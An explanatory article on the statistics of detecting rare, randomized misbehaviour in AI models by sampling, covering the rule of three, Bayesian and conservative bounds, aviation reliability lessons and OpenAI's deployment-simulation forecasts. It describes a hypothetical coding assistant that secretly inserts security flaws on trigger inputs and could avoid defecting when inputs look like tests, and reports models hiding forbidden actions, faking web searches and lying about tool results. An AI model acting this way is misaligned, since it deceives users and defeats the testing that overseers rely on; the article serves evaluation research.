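# Detecting rare, randomized misbehaviour in AI models by sampling their behaviour, and the statistical limits of doing so

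## What is a model that misbehaves rarely and at random?

Rare, randomized misbehaviour is unwanted behaviour that an AI model shows on a small share of inputs, and not necessarily every time it receives them. Before release, developers mostly look for it by running the model on a collection of tasks, reading the outputs and inferring how the model will behave when customers use it. This is sampling, much as a factory tests some of the light bulbs from a batch. A defect that occurs once in a million items will probably not turn up in a sample of a thousand. AI models are harder to sample than light bulbs because the same model can give a good answer and a bad one to an identical request, and its chance of failing can depend on some detail of the request that no tester thought to vary.

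A language model can respond differently to the same input because its output is drawn at random, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the output is, in principle, a fixed function of the input. Products usually run at a temperature above zero.

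### The coding assistant

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, work through the case of a company that has built a coding assistant. The company runs it on 1,000 test tasks. If it then releases the assistant, customers will use it 10,000 times. On each task the assistant either complies, by writing secure code, or defects, by writing code with a security flaw in it, and the company releases it only if no defection turns up in the tests. (Ten uses per test is generous to the tester, since real products see far more use than that.)

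A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the assistant turns a task into code. Write p(x) for the chance that the policy defects when it receives the input x. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability of x. A tester can measure it by running x many times and counting the failures. The overall defection rate p is the average of these chances over the test distribution, the population from which test inputs come:

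p = Σ P(x) · p(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of drawing input x. The chance of drawing x and then seeing a defection on it is P(x) · p(x), and summing this over all inputs gives the chance of a defection on a random draw. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's failure rate in the same way.

Now suppose the assistant inserts flaws only into code that checks passwords, and does so half the time. Suppose also that one test task in 500 calls for such code. The password tasks are the assistant's trigger set, the inputs on which the policy may defect. Their share of the test inputs is the trigger mass, ε = 0.002. The chance of a defection on a password task is the conditional defection rate, q = 0.5. The assistant never defects on other tasks, so p = εq = 0.001, and the company should expect one flaw in 1,000 tests and ten in 10,000 uses.

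The figure of ten holds only if customers bring password tasks as often as the testers did. The deployment distribution, from which real inputs come, has its own trigger mass, δ. If one customer task in 50 involves passwords, the rate in use is δq = 0.01, and 10,000 uses yield a hundred flaws even though the policy has not changed. The value of q can also vary between password tasks. In that case p = εq still holds with q as the average, but that average can also change when the mix of inputs changes.

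No one needs to have specified the trigger set. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, defines it through a hidden yes-or-no variable that the model computes from its input. In one example, which involves no ill intent, a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow is bought by someone who drives in a snowy region on nearly every trip. Srivastava's formula also allows for failures outside the trigger set, which real systems have. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 50 coding tasks, each with 121 variants of an instruction that had no bearing on the code. Without the added phrases, 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. Neither rate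 is rare, but the results fit the definition above with a background rate added, because an input feature that should be irrelevant changes the probability of a failure, and chance determines whether any given program has one.

### Three assistants with the same rate

Many policies have p = 0.001. A scattered assistant defects with probability 0.001 on every task, while a concentrated assistant always defects on one task in a thousand and never on the rest. The mixed assistant is the one with the password habit.

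| Assistant | Trigger mass ε | Conditional rate q | Chance that a failed task fails again on a rerun | Chance of seeing a flaw: 1,000 tasks, one run each | Chance of seeing a flaw: 100 tasks, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 63% | 63% |
| Concentrated | 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 63% | 10% |
| Mixed | 0.002 | 0.5 | 50% | 63% | 18% |

If every test uses a fresh task and runs it once, each test has a 0.001 chance of showing a flaw for any of the three assistants. The counts of passes and failures then follow the same distribution for all three, so no statistic computed from the counts alone can tell them apart. Running the same task several times can. For the scattered assistant, ten runs of one task are as useful as single runs of ten new tasks, but for the concentrated assistant, nine of the ten runs add no information.

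The three assistants differ in whether the randomness comes from which input arrives or from which output the model produces for it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two sources using a standard identity, the law of total variance. The variance of a test result equals the variance of p(x) across inputs (data noise) plus the average variance of the outcome on a fixed input (prediction noise). The total is p(1 − p), or 0.000999, for all three assistants. It is all prediction noise for the scattered assistant, all data noise for the concentrated assistant, and almost exactly half of each for the mixed assistant.

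*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) divides earlier work on rare events in the same way, and two studies are the clearest examples of each kind. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran small models at temperature zero on about four billion random inputs, so only the input was random. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) instead fixed 20 prompts and drew 50 million responses to each.

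The best evidence that real models' failures are concentrated on particular inputs comes from Kim and colleagues. They took school mathematics problems, varied the names and numbers to get roughly 100,000 versions of each, and looked at where three fairly small models went wrong. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came with a single value, the fraction 2/7. Asked for two sevenths of 84, the model would answer 12 instead of 24. The other two models had problems with similar concentrations of failures, at 86% and 81%. However, the experimenters counted a failure only when a majority vote over many runs came out wrong, and such a vote is designed to filter out scattered errors. The result therefore shows that concentrated faults exist, but is weaker evidence about their share of the failures that a user would meet in a single run.

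However, Jones and colleagues found many prompts with elicitation probabilities above zero but under 1%, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that appeared ineffective on most attempts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful responses at every temperature tested, including low ones, and warns against relying on three or fewer runs per prompt. Real models probably combine both patterns, with p(x) spread over many orders of magnitude.

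The shape also affects how often the assistant can fail if traffic shifts towards the worst inputs, by accident or because an attacker steers it there. The scattered assistant still fails once in a thousand tasks, but the mixed one can fail up to half the time, and the concentrated one can fail every time. Wu and Hilton give this risk as their reason for caring about inputs that almost never appear in testing.

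### Detecting, estimating and finding

"Testing for rare failures" can mean any of three tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Detecting misbehaviour means establishing that its rate is above zero. For a model that runs above temperature zero, the rate is almost always above zero, because almost any string of tokens, including a program with a security hole, has some positive probability. Detection becomes informative when the question is whether the rate exceeds a threshold, or when one confirmed case of the failure would change the whole assessment. The company in the example treats defection as that kind of failure, so it will not release the model if testing finds a single flaw.

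Estimating p means giving a value for it, and bounding p means giving a value it is unlikely to exceed. Wu and Hilton point out that when p is well below 1/n, where n is the number of test samples, the observed failure rate is almost always zero, whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Finding a failure means producing an actual input or transcript that shows it, which an engineer needs to understand the fault or train it away. Xun and colleagues treat this as a problem in its own right. They want examples that are typical of how the model really fails, since a contrived example may have little to do with the failures users would meet. Running the model until it fails gives typical examples, but each one takes an average of 1/p runs (1,000 for the coding assistant and 100,000 for the rarest behaviours in their benchmark). None of the shortcuts they tried both took little compute and produced typical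 examples. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses a more practical version of the problem, in which a tester has run every prompt a few times and must decide which of those that passed to run again.

Finding one example of a failure proves that it is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. If an attacker needs a month to build one prompt that makes the assistant write a flaw, we still don't know whether customers will see ten flaws or none. Conversely, Wu and Hilton hope for methods that could estimate how often a failure happens even when the inputs that cause it are hard to find. Early versions of such methods exist, but the ones that did best in their experiments work by searching for failing inputs, so for now finding failures and estimating their frequency are less separate in practice than in theory.

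A release decision needs the bound. More exactly, it needs an upper limit on the rate in use, which the company can multiply by the number of uses and weigh against the harm of each failure. Jones and colleagues name the relevant quantity the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all uses:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(x_N))

With N = 10,000 uses and traffic like the tests, the chance of at least one flaw is more than 99.99% for the scattered, concentrated and mixed assistants. If the company can tolerate ten flaws among 10,000 programs, p = 0.001 is acceptable. But if a single flaw could open a confidential government system, p has to be far below 1/10,000, and 1,000 tests are too few to measure a rate that low by counting flaws. Searching for examples can still help: any that are found help with the repair, and a bad enough one may lead the company to reject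 the assistant early. But a search that finds none does not provide an upper bound on p.

Large numbers of uses are why such small rates deserve the effort. A failure with a probability of one in a million, in a product that handles a million queries a day, happens about once a day:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 1

That is an average, and more than a third of days would pass without a failure. Many products are much bigger. People were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, and at that volume the same rate gives 2,500 failures a day. By contrast, Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers of the work by Jones and colleagues, describes evaluations run on thousands of examples. Even much larger tests can miss rare failures. OpenAI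 replays past conversations with a new model before releasing it, but a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

### Accident and intent

A security flaw can get into the assistant's code for different reasons. Kovařík and colleagues list insufficient capability, ordinary bugs, goals that the model acquired in training and its developers would reject, and outside sabotage, such as poisoned training data. Strictly, only an output that serves an aim the developers would reject is a defection; the rest are mistakes. The formulas for p, ε and q are the same for both. But mistakes have no tendency to avoid tests, whereas a model with its own aim might refrain from defecting when an input looks like a test, defect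 at a rate low enough to escape detection, or favour flaws that look like carelessness.

It is often impossible to tell the two apart by looking at outputs. CrowdStrike could not establish why DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned Tibet. Its researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had trained the model to do this. They suggested that the behaviour was a side effect of political training, which had led the model to associate certain names with bad things in general.

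Most measurements so far are of accidents, or of behaviour that nobody has tied to a lasting aim. Kim and colleagues counted wrong answers to school mathematics problems, caused by errors such as faulty multiplication, needless unit conversion or misreading the question. Xun and colleagues used stand-ins for misbehaviour, such as profanity and stray Chinese characters, that a simple text search can find. Williams and colleagues measured "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 in real ChatGPT traffic. This is a less clear case, because it is deceptive and OpenAI classes it as misaligned, but it looks more like a bad habit from training than a plan.

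Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives the closest thing to a measured rate of deliberate misconduct. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide what they had done. In its risk report on the same model, Anthropic wrote that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that the company did not believe it had dangerous coherent goals.

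## How many samples does it take, and what does a clean run prove?

If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 interactions, a tester needs about 69,000 tests for an even chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once, and about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic gave that rate as the upper limit for concealed rule-breaking by early versions of Mythos Preview. Engineers applied the formula behind these figures to aircraft software long before anyone applied it to language models. The same formula shows how common the misbehaviour could still be after a clean run, a series of tests in which it never appeared.

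### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose every test has the same probability p of showing a failure, and no test affects another. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who will accept a probability η of missing the behaviour needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ η. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − p) almost equals p when p is small, gives

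n ≥ ln(1/η) / p

For a 5% chance of a miss, ln(1/0.05) is very nearly 3, so the tester needs about 3/p tests.

| Failure rate p | Tests for a 50% chance of seeing a failure | Tests for 95% | Tests for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

A tenfold drop in p requires ten times as many tests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. The company with the coding assistant, whose defection rate is 0.001, runs 1,000 tests and so has a 37% chance of seeing no defections. It could cut that chance to 5% with 3,000 tests, provided its grader (the person or model that labels the outputs) recognises every flaw.

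Retesting makes a misleading clean run more likely. Suppose the company finds a flaw, retrains the assistant in a way that does not lower p, and runs 1,000 fresh tests. If it allows itself up to three runs in all, the chance that one of them comes out clean is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. A clean third run should reassure the company less than a clean first run, because two versions have already failed.

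### What a clean run rules out

In practice the company does not know p. It has a clean run and wants to know which rates the run makes implausible. One answer is any rate so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives an upper bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 1,000 clean tests, the exact bound is 0.00299, so the company's clean run is compatible with its customers receiving about 30 insecure programs in 10,000 uses.

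The exact bound is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also covers runs with failures. Its one-sided upper limit after x failures is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing x or fewer failures. When n is large, this limit is about 3.0/n after no failures, 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. A two-sided interval splits the 5% between its two ends, so its upper limit after a clean run is higher, at about 3.7/n. The more familiar interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless after a clean run because the observed rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, which gives the interval zero width.

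Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The figure is easily misread as a 95% probability that this particular system is better than the bound. Calculating that probability also requires a belief about the system from before the test.

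By the rule of three, the company needs about 3N clean tests to bound the failure rate at 1/N, which keeps the expected number of failures in N uses at or below one. For 10,000 uses, that is 30,000 tests. But if the expected number of failures is one, the chance of at least one is still 63%. To keep that chance under 5%, the company has to lower the bound to about 0.051/N, which takes about 58.4N clean tests, or 584,000 for 10,000 uses.

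The best-known application of this arithmetic is to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years.

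Measuring a rate costs much more than bounding it. The standard error of an observed failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error r, which for small p is about 1/√(np), and solving for n gives

n ≈ 1/(p r²)

In other words, the tester has to see about 1/r² failures, however rare they are. Estimating the coding assistant's failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes 100 failures, and therefore about 100,000 tests. Kalra and Paddock wanted a 95% confidence interval extending 20% either side of the estimate, which requires 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. They also calculated that if the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

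### Predicting the next 10,000 uses

The company would probably rather know how likely it is, after 1,000 clean tests, that 10,000 uses will go by without a flaw. Bayesian statistics can answer this, but only if the company states its prior, which is how plausible it found each value of p before testing.

Take the prior that treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A clean run of n tests reweights each rate by the chance of a clean run at that rate, (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging the chance of N further successes, (1 − p)ᴺ, over the reweighted rates gives

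∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᴺ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

With n = 1,000 and N = 10,000, this comes to 1,001/11,001, or about 9%. When N equals n, the chance is close to a half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same rule for software that runs continuously. After a period without failure, the odds are even that the software will run for an equally long period without failing. An assessor with no other evidence would therefore have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

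The answer depends heavily on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, which raises the chance of 10,000 clean uses from 9% to 30%. Now suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its assistant never defects, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates. The same 1,000 tests then give a 99.9% chance of 10,000 clean uses. This is because almost all of the evenly spread half is on rates high enough for 1,000 tests to expose, so a clean run shifts nearly all the probability to "never defects". The company did not mean to assume that rates such as 0.0003 were almost impossible, but its prior gave them almost no probability.

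Littlewood and Strigini show that if an assessor sees software run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has even odds of lasting a million, the assessor must already have believed something very close to that. In one of their worked cases, the test raised the assessor's probability of a million failure-free hours from 46% to 50%.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a reply to this problem. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "there is a 50% chance that the software has no dangerous fault", and considers every prior that agrees with them. The assessor then reports the worst prediction that any of those priors gives. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, apply this to aircraft. Let f be the probability that the software is free of faults. If faulty software fails at rate p, the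 chance of N clean uses after n clean tests is

[f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᴺ] / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst case puts all the remaining belief on the single value of p that makes this fraction smallest. For the coding assistant, with f = 0.5, that is p ≈ 0.0003, which gives a fraction of 0.60. The fraction is this low because an assistant with that rate has a 75% chance of passing 1,000 tests but only a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 uses. The company can therefore defend a claim of at least a 60% chance, not 99.9%. If it can justify f = 0.9, the figure rises to 93%. With f = 0 the figure is zero, because a conservative assessor with no prior grounds for trust can always suppose a rate at which the assistant passes the tests and then fails in use.

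A conservative analysis can require less testing. Zhao and colleagues reworked the RAND calculation for an assessor who has 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. To conclude with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, that assessor needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence needs 476 million. In both cases, no amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the cars are more than a hundred times safer, because nothing in the assessor's stated beliefs favours a lower death rate.

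The most pessimistic prior for one claim can be too optimistic for another, so an assessor who finds the most pessimistic prior for an upper bound on p cannot reuse it to predict the number of clean uses. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress this point in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* and extend the method to beliefs about several ranges of failure rate and to runs that contain failures.

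For language models, the hardest part is justifying a value for f. Aviation assessors can point to detailed development standards and to the record of earlier systems built the same way. Nobody has a comparable record of language models that stayed free of a given kind of misconduct over years of use. A model that runs above temperature zero also cannot strictly have a zero rate, but that matters less, because replacing "never defects" with "defects less than once in a hundred million tasks" barely changes the 60%. Either claim still needs a probability, and a long clean run cannot justify one, for the reason Littlewood and Strigini gave.

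The conservative calculation supports releasing a system in stages. With f = 0.5, a company that has 1,000 clean tests can claim at least an 83% chance that the next 1,000 uses will be clean. If they are, it has 2,000 clean runs and can make the same claim about the next 2,000. An aircraft type makes thousands of test flights and, if successful, may make a hundred million flights in service. Rushby and colleagues suggest that in practice certification also works in stages, because regulators only need confidence in the first few months of a small fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". Staging limits how many uses go by before the company learns that it was wrong, provided someone notices the failures, but it does not lower the failure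 rate.

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, describes the same incentive to learn from release. A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive in six weeks the miles that would take 100 cars more than 12 years, so the quickest way to get the evidence is to put the cars on the road.

Updates complicate the staging argument, because a clean run directly tests only the version that produced it. Zhao and colleagues consider a car with 69 million clean miles whose maker then changes the software. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles to support the old claim. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, well over twice what the first version needed. The requirement can exceed the original one because the first assessment relied on a strong belief that the car had met its safety target, and only part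 of that belief carries over at 80% confidence.

### More inputs or more outputs?

The company also has to decide how to spread its samples across tasks. With a budget of 10,000, it can run 10,000 tasks once each or 1,000 tasks ten times each.

Let m be the number of inputs and k the number of outputs per input. A random input falls in the trigger set with probability ε. If it does, at least one of its k outputs shows a defection with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. The whole run misses the behaviour with probability

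[1 − ε(1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)]ᵐ

Take a password habit half as common as before, with ε = 0.001 and q = 0.5.

| Inputs m | Outputs per input k | Chance of missing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 100 | 90% |

The first output on a trigger input reveals the habit with probability q. A second output on the same input helps only if the first didn't reveal the habit, so it adds q(1 − q) to the chance of detection, and the k-th adds q(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹. Each repeat adds less than the one before, while the first output on a new input always has probability εq of revealing the habit. For a fixed number of samples, taking one output per input is therefore never worse than repeating inputs. The loss from repeating is tiny when q is small. At q = 0.001, ten outputs on a trigger input reveal the habit 0.996% of the time, compared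 with 1% if each output added the full q.

When fresh inputs are expensive, however, it can be better to run each one many times. Suppose that writing a realistic task costs as much as running the model 20 times, and that q is 0.05. Running each task about 23 times is then best, and finds nearly seven times as many trigger inputs per dollar as running each task once. Repeated runs are also needed to tell concentrated failures from scattered ones, and to measure the elicitation probability of a prompt that red-teamers (people who search deliberately for failures) already suspect.

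*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) provides empirical evidence for sampling each prompt repeatedly. Broadwater tested several models on about 90 safety and security prompts from an existing benchmark. Models that scored similarly on the usual shallow test, with three outputs per prompt at temperature zero, had substantially different failure rates when Broadwater sampled the same prompts with more outputs each, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Because the deeper runs changed the temperature as well as the number of outputs, repetition alone may not explain the whole difference. Broadwater also counted gibberish as a failure, so the rates are a poor guide to deliberate misconduct.

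Statisticians summarise the cost of repetition as an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would estimate the rate equally well:

effective n = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two outputs on the same input. It equals the share of the total variance that is data noise, so it is 0 for the scattered assistant and 1 for the concentrated one. For an assistant with a small trigger set and a constant q, ρ is close to q. With 1,000 tasks, ten outputs per task and q = 0.5, the denominator is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 1,800. Putting 1,800 into the detection formula gives a miss probability of about 41%. This is close to the exact 37%, but differs because the formula for effective size measures precision, not detection.

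After a clean run the tester has no failures from which to estimate ρ, so it is safest to assume that a failing input fails every time, and to count only inputs. The upper bound is then 3/m, however many outputs each input produced. If the company runs 1,000 tasks ten times each and sees no flaw, the bound that holds for every pattern of failure is 3/1,000, or 30 flaws in 10,000 uses. Dividing 3 by the 10,000 outputs would give a bound of three flaws, which may be too low if the same tasks tend to fail repeatedly.

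Inputs can be related to each other too. Ten variants of one template, or fifty steps in one long session, may all succeed or fail for the same reason. To account for this, *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with a user's files and tools, resamples whole source tasks. It draws 76 source tasks at random with replacement, keeps every test case derived from each one, recalculates the failure rate, and repeats this 5,000 times to see how much the rate varies. This method is sound when the original run contains failures. If the run is clean, every resample is clean too, and the resulting interval has zero width. Counting the clusters of related inputs and applying the rule of three to that count is crude, but it still gives an upper bound above zero.

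Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which even slight departures from independence between tests significantly affected conservative predictions.

### What happened when engineers needed one in a billion

Aviation engineers met the limits of this arithmetic early because their target failure rates are so low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a flight system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours. A laboratory testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, and one testing 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. That single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

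They then examined whether repairing bugs could bring a program to the target. Reliability growth models fit a curve to a program's failure rate as engineers find and remove bugs, then extrapolate it to predict the effect of further repairs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs, and the fitted curve predicted that removing 23 bugs would be enough to meet the target. But a bug has to cause a failure before anyone can remove it, and waiting for the 23rd alone to do so would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Common bugs show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. A company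 that trains away each defection it observes should expect the same pattern.

One of Butler and Finelli's calculations is more encouraging for testing language models. The wait is shorter if a system receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly in the laboratory. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year wait drops to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Language model developers, however, can run many short conversations at once. Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses per prompt, which would have been infeasible for a flight computer. The advantage is much smaller for agents whose tasks last hours.

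In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubtful parts were now the test harness, the software that imitates real conditions, and the test oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. A laboratory that runs 3 million tests to rule out a failure rate of one in a million needs a grader that will not miss even one failure. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected a common reading of their work. They had never set a fixed limit on what testing could prove, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

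Aviation and nuclear regulators responded differently. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation guidelines of the time set no numerical requirements for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy figures, and called for good development practice instead. Under Britain's nuclear guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better had to get it from separate and redundant safety mechanisms. The nuclear rule has the advantage that designers must allow for the uncertainty, whereas the aviation approach relies on a very low failure rate that no one has proved.

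Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure, and criticises benchmarks for reporting only the share of past answers that were right. Its method groups tasks into fields such as law and coding, and uses results for one kind of coding task to help estimate reliability on another. It starts from a set of priors and returns a range of answers, which shows how much the conclusion depends on opinion. It assumes that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, which the paper acknowledges is wrong for agents that carry information from step to step. The result also depends on the deployment distribution,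 which reliability engineers call the operational profile.

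## Do rates measured in tests carry over to real use?

A failure rate measured in tests, or an upper bound from a run with no failures, carries over to real use only if the test inputs resemble the real ones in whatever feature triggers the failure. If customers bring password tasks ten times as often as the testers did, the coding assistant's defection rate in use could be ten times the bound. More tests from the same source would lower the bound but not the factor of ten, and the company cannot correct for that factor unless it already suspects that password tasks trigger defection.

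The formulas also assume that the result of one test does not affect another. This assumption is reasonable for separate conversations but much less so for agents that read each other's work.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far test rates differ from real rates, using a method they call deployment simulation. They took recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and the share it flagged was their forecast of the rate in real use. After the release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

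The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. The sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Eleven of the 20 categories are forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

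The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most convincing part of the study, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

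For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These exist for only nine categories of forbidden content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where they produced no failures from any model and so indicated no direction. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. Only four of the 13 large changes come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts, though the simulation got all four right.

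Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that gets this ordering right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

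The simulation did not clearly beat that simple assumption. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average on the preregistered score, which measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts. The test for an improvement gave p = 0.66, which is no evidence of one. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so the old figures were already good forecasts. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a company deciding on a release doesn't yet know which categories will change.

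| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools, which nobody could have inferred from the old rate. It also made the largest error, underestimating calculator hacking (pretended web searches) by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. For a release decision, the occasional very large error matters more than the median, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can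 rely on the current method.

The evidence that simulation estimates rates better than challenging prompts do is also not conclusive. The p-value was 0.13 for the forecasts made before release and 0.006 for the blind ones. After looking at the outcomes, the researchers corrected a mistake that had handicapped the challenging prompts, which raised the second value to 0.047. They ask readers not to treat the corrected value as confirmatory. All of these comparisons are also between one set of grader labels and another, so if the grader misses some kind of misbehaviour equally often before and after release, the forecast will look accurate while both rates are too low.

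### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the model's real operating conditions. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's period and on conversations from its own.

When GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, the inputs match real use, so any difference between the replayed rate and the real rate measures the error from the environment. The two replays differ only in their inputs, so the difference between their rates measures the error from shifted inputs. One error can raise the estimated rate while the other lowers it, partly cancelling it out.

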